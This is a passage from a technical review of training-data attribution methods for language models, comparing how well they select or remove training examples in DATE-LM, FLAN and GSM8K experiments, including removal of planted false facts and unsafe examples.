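Repeating a whole pretraining run usually takes too much compute, so *DATE-LM* repeats only a short final stage. It starts from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on web text for either 10,000 or 30,000 steps. It then selects 100,000 texts from a pool of a million new ones and trains the model on them for 200 more steps while lowering the learning rate. The queries come from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but the evaluation uses seven other tasks, so the selected texts have to improve the model more broadly.

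All the methods beat random selection by small margins. From the earlier checkpoint, average accuracy was 46.73% with random texts and 47.56% with GradCos. From the later one, it was 49.83% with random texts and 50.26% with GradCos. The best result from the later checkpoint, 50.63%, came from choosing texts with a classifier that rates how educational they are and doesn't use attribution. Repeated runs of the same method differed by at most about 0.1 points, so the gains are probably real.

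In one variant, the researchers trained the model for one step on each candidate text separately and measured the actual change in loss on the queries. Selecting texts by these measured effects gave 50.36%, only 0.10 points more than GradCos, so errors in estimating the effect of one step made little difference here. The result is more likely limited by the choice of queries, the interactions between texts, or the difference between training for one step and for 200.

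The gains also depended on random noise that the researchers added to the scores before taking the top 100,000. The noise spreads the selection over more kinds of text. They tried four noise levels and reported the best for each method. With too much or too little noise, an attribution method could do worse than random selection.

### Why attribution sometimes beats random selection

With most attribution methods, training on the highest-scored 1% of CIFAR-10 images did worse than training on a random 1%. On FLAN, selecting 1% of the pool with similar methods did much better than selecting it at random. The FLAN experiments differ from the image test in three obvious ways: the model is pretrained, most of the pool has little to do with the target, and the target is a single task. But all three are also broadly true of the Llama-3.1-8B experiments, where ordinary attribution usually failed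 to beat random selection, so these conditions may help but aren't enough on their own.

A narrow selection does less damage to a pretrained model than to an image network trained from scratch, because the pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs. Pretraining doesn't fully prevent the damage, as the results for first-order influence on GSM8K show. The pretraining experiment in *DATE-LM* comes closest to testing the effect of pretraining directly, since it used the same procedure at two stages of training. Every method's gain over random selection was smaller at the later stage. More pretraining therefore seems to reduce the benefit of selection, though two checkpoints of one model are weak evidence.

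Much of the advantage on FLAN probably comes from avoiding irrelevant data. If the 66 tasks make up equal shares of the pool, each has about 1,500 examples, and a random selection of 1,000 contains only about 15 for the target task. A method that ranks examples from the target task highly can fill most of its selection with them, and the attribution methods do rank them highly. In a separate test by Sun and colleagues, the top-ranked training example came from the query's own task 86% of the time with AirRep and 72% with the version of LoGra used for selection.

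GSM8K results from larger models give some support to the idea that the benefit of selection depends on the data pool. With RDS+, Llama-3.1-8B reached about the same accuracy in both studies, 59.6% and 58.44%. Random selection reached 59.6% with the Tulu 3 pool but only 46.75% with the other pool. Tulu 3 may contain so much useful mathematics that a random 5% is enough, leaving little room for a selection method to improve on it. The studies also trained and evaluated their models differently, so the pool may not explain the whole difference.

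The size of the selection matters for the same reason. If 3% of a pool is useful, a random selection of 1,000 examples includes about 30 useful ones, and a random selection of 10,000 includes about 300. Those 300 may already be enough, while an attribution method that keeps choosing similar examples gains little from selecting more. This fits the stronger results for random selection at 10,000 and 13,534 examples, but those experiments also used other models and pools.

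Global scores lose the most information when the selected data must cover unrelated queries. Selecting data for one task avoids this, but none of these experiments isolates that advantage by selecting from the same pool both for one task and for many. Even a single task can require several kinds of example, so redundancy remains a problem.

The selection rule is the only factor that an experiment isolates. Heo and colleagues kept the model, pool, task and gradients the same, and adding the interaction term changed the result from worse than random selection to better. The best-rank rule on FLAN also spreads the selection across queries. With 100 queries and 1,000 places, it always includes the ten highest-ranked examples for every query, which first-order influence does not guarantee. The difference between the rules could explain much of the disagreement between the FLAN and Llama experiments.

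Another useful baseline would be a random sample of the target task's own training examples. If attribution beat random selection from the whole pool but not this sample, its advantage would come from picking out examples of the target task. Varying the amount of irrelevant data in the pool would then show how much this helps.

### Removing the selected examples

The removal experiments in *DATE-LM* resemble the brittleness test. In the experiment with planted false facts, the researchers fine-tuned models on 5,473 factual statements, some of which they had made false by consistently replacing one answer with another, such as "Microsoft" with "Google". They evaluated only questions to which the fine-tuned model had given the false answer in all five attempts, so the rate of false answers was 100% before any removal. The table gives the rate, in percent, after they deleted the ten top-ranked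 examples for each replaced answer and retrained.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| RepSim | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| GradDot | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| GradCos | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| EK-FAC | 15.5 | 14.8 | – |

These decreases are surprisingly large, because the training set has about 60 false statements per replacement, and more than 50 with the same false answer remain after the deletion. Some of the decrease probably comes from retraining itself. Before any deletion, Pythia-1B gave the planted false answer to only 9.1% of all validation questions, so many of the selected cases may have been borderline. The experiment has no random-removal baseline to show how many false answers would have disappeared anyway.

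The differences between methods are more informative, because every method started from the same questions for a given model. On Llama-3.1-8B, GradCos and RepSim retrieved the false statements almost equally well, with recall at 50 of 0.626 and 0.625. After retraining, the false-answer rate was 1.0% for GradCos and 20.2% for RepSim. GradCos may have found the statements that mattered most, but the published rates average over repeated answers, not repeated training runs, so chance in training could also explain part of the gap.

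A test on true facts gave a mismatch between retrieval and removal similar to the one in the earlier comparison of TRAK and BM25. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 found 86.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS found 3.6%. Yet when the researchers deleted each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model still answered 39.3% of the questions correctly after BM25's deletions and only 29.3% after LESS's.

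In the remaining experiment, on unsafe responses, the researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they deleted the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe, retrained the model, and measured how often it fully complied with harmful requests. LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, ahead of RepSim and two dedicated safety methods. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

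Individual results were still noisy. On one dataset, deleting the examples that LESS selected lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 40.7% to 22.7%, below the 32.0% of a model fine-tuned on no unsafe examples. On another, RepSim identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but compliance rose from 60.0% to 74.0% after they were removed. Repeated training and a random-removal baseline would show how much of these changes came from deleting those particular examples.

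Dagli and colleagues ran removal tests only on small image and tabular models. Deleting the examples that STRIDE ranked highest for a query lowered the probability of the predicted class much more than random deletion did, although TRAK was sometimes stronger on clothing images. For pretrained language models, they avoided retraining by instead taking one training step on the top-ranked examples and comparing the change in the query's log-probability with the change after a step on random examples.

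The differences were tiny, at most 0.0125 per token, and ten of the twelve were negative. The paper treats negative values as success, but under its printed formula they mean the selected examples helped the query less than random ones did. Unless the sign in the formula is a misprint, this test counts against STRIDE.

### Both tests on one model

*DATE-LM* includes both keeping and removal experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the top-ranked examples from GradCos and LESS gave averages of 60.6% and 61.2% over the three tasks, below the 61.8% for random selection. In the removal experiments, GradCos eliminated nearly all the planted false answers, and LESS reduced unsafe responses more than the alternatives. RepSim averaged slightly better than random when keeping examples (62.1%) but did worse than GradCos and LESS in most removal comparisons.

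One would expect this if gradients are good at finding the examples behind a specific behaviour but poor at assembling a varied training set. The experiments don't establish it, because they used different training data and different queries, and one kept 10,000 examples while the other removed only 10 per replaced answer or 30 in total. A direct comparison would rank the Tulu 3 pool once for GSM8K, fine-tune one model on the top 10,000 examples and another on the remaining 190,000, and compare both with models fine-tuned on random subsets of the same sizes.
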